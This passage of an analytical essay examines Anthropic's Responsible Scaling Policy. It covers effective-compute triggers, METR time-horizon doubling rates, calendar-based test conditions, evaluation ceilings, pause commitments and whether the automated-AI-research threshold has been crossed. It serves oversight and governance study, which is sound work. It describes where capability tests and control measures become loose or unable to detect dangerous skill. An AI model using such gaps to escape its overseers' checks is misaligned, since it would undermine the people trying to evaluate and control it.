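Effective Compute expresses a performance gain as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a pretrained model does as well as the old model would have done with four times the training compute, the gain counts as a fourfold increase, even if better algorithms produced some of it. This avoids the problem with percentage points. If quadrupling compute typically halved the error rate, for example, rises from 98% to 99% and from 80% to 90% would both trigger testing. Anthropic acknowledged that how to measure Effective Compute was an open research question.

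A fourfold increase in effective compute still doesn't limit how much the horizon can grow, because nobody has established how many times the horizon doubles with each such increase. Version 3.4 gives a hypothetical baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, and the horizon would grow sixfold in that time at METR's 89-day doubling time. The six-month condition would trigger testing before the fourfold increase was complete.

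The second condition measures fine-tuning gains in calendar time because Anthropic had no better metric, but six months can contain very different amounts of progress. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first measured, horizons grow 1.8 times in six months, and success on any one task can rise by at most 22 percentage points. At 89 days, horizons grow 4.1 times and success can rise by as much as 48 points. The same rule therefore became looser as progress sped up. Training a model to recover from its mistakes happens after pretraining, so a gain in recovery might count only towards the calendar condition.

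The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected instead that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had met either condition, and it asked for a firm commitment to comprehensive tests at least every six months. A reply said the policy already required this.

Version 2.2 included informal versions of a forecast and a cap. Testers had to estimate how the model would perform on the same tasks at the next round, and if a model was barely below a dangerous threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit the next step to less than a fourfold increase. Neither was binding in the way the table of growth limits would be.

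The tests also had a ceiling. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out dangerous skill at AI research. Once models can do those tasks, the tests no longer show how far the models are from dangerous skill. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its first threshold for AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

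Anthropic had also relied on smooth progress when it reviewed the policy's first year. It admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, but it judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale. The *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among its limitations. Both can be true because per-step reliability compounds, so smooth growth in the horizon can produce a sudden change in results on a test of fixed length.

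Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of the old system. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly". Some flexibility is reasonable, since the old number rested on a metric that Anthropic could not measure well. But outsiders can't check whether the company has applied the word correctly, and a developer comparing single-step scores of 98% and 99% could honestly decide that the gain wasn't significant.

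The new policy is also less strict about what happens after a test. Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of all competitors. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It says it can still pause in other cases, as it did in November when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, six weeks is a little under half a doubling.

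Version 3.4 does include a numerical test for how fast capabilities grow. One way to cross its threshold for automated AI research is for the rate of progress to double, probably because of AI's own contribution, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. Whether the rate has doubled can also depend on the unit used to measure progress. In Anthropic's hypothetical, doubling the rate means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold, but an index of benchmark scores might give a different answer for the same year.

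The interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 times includes values on both sides of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR still concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold "has already been crossed", as thezvi records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.
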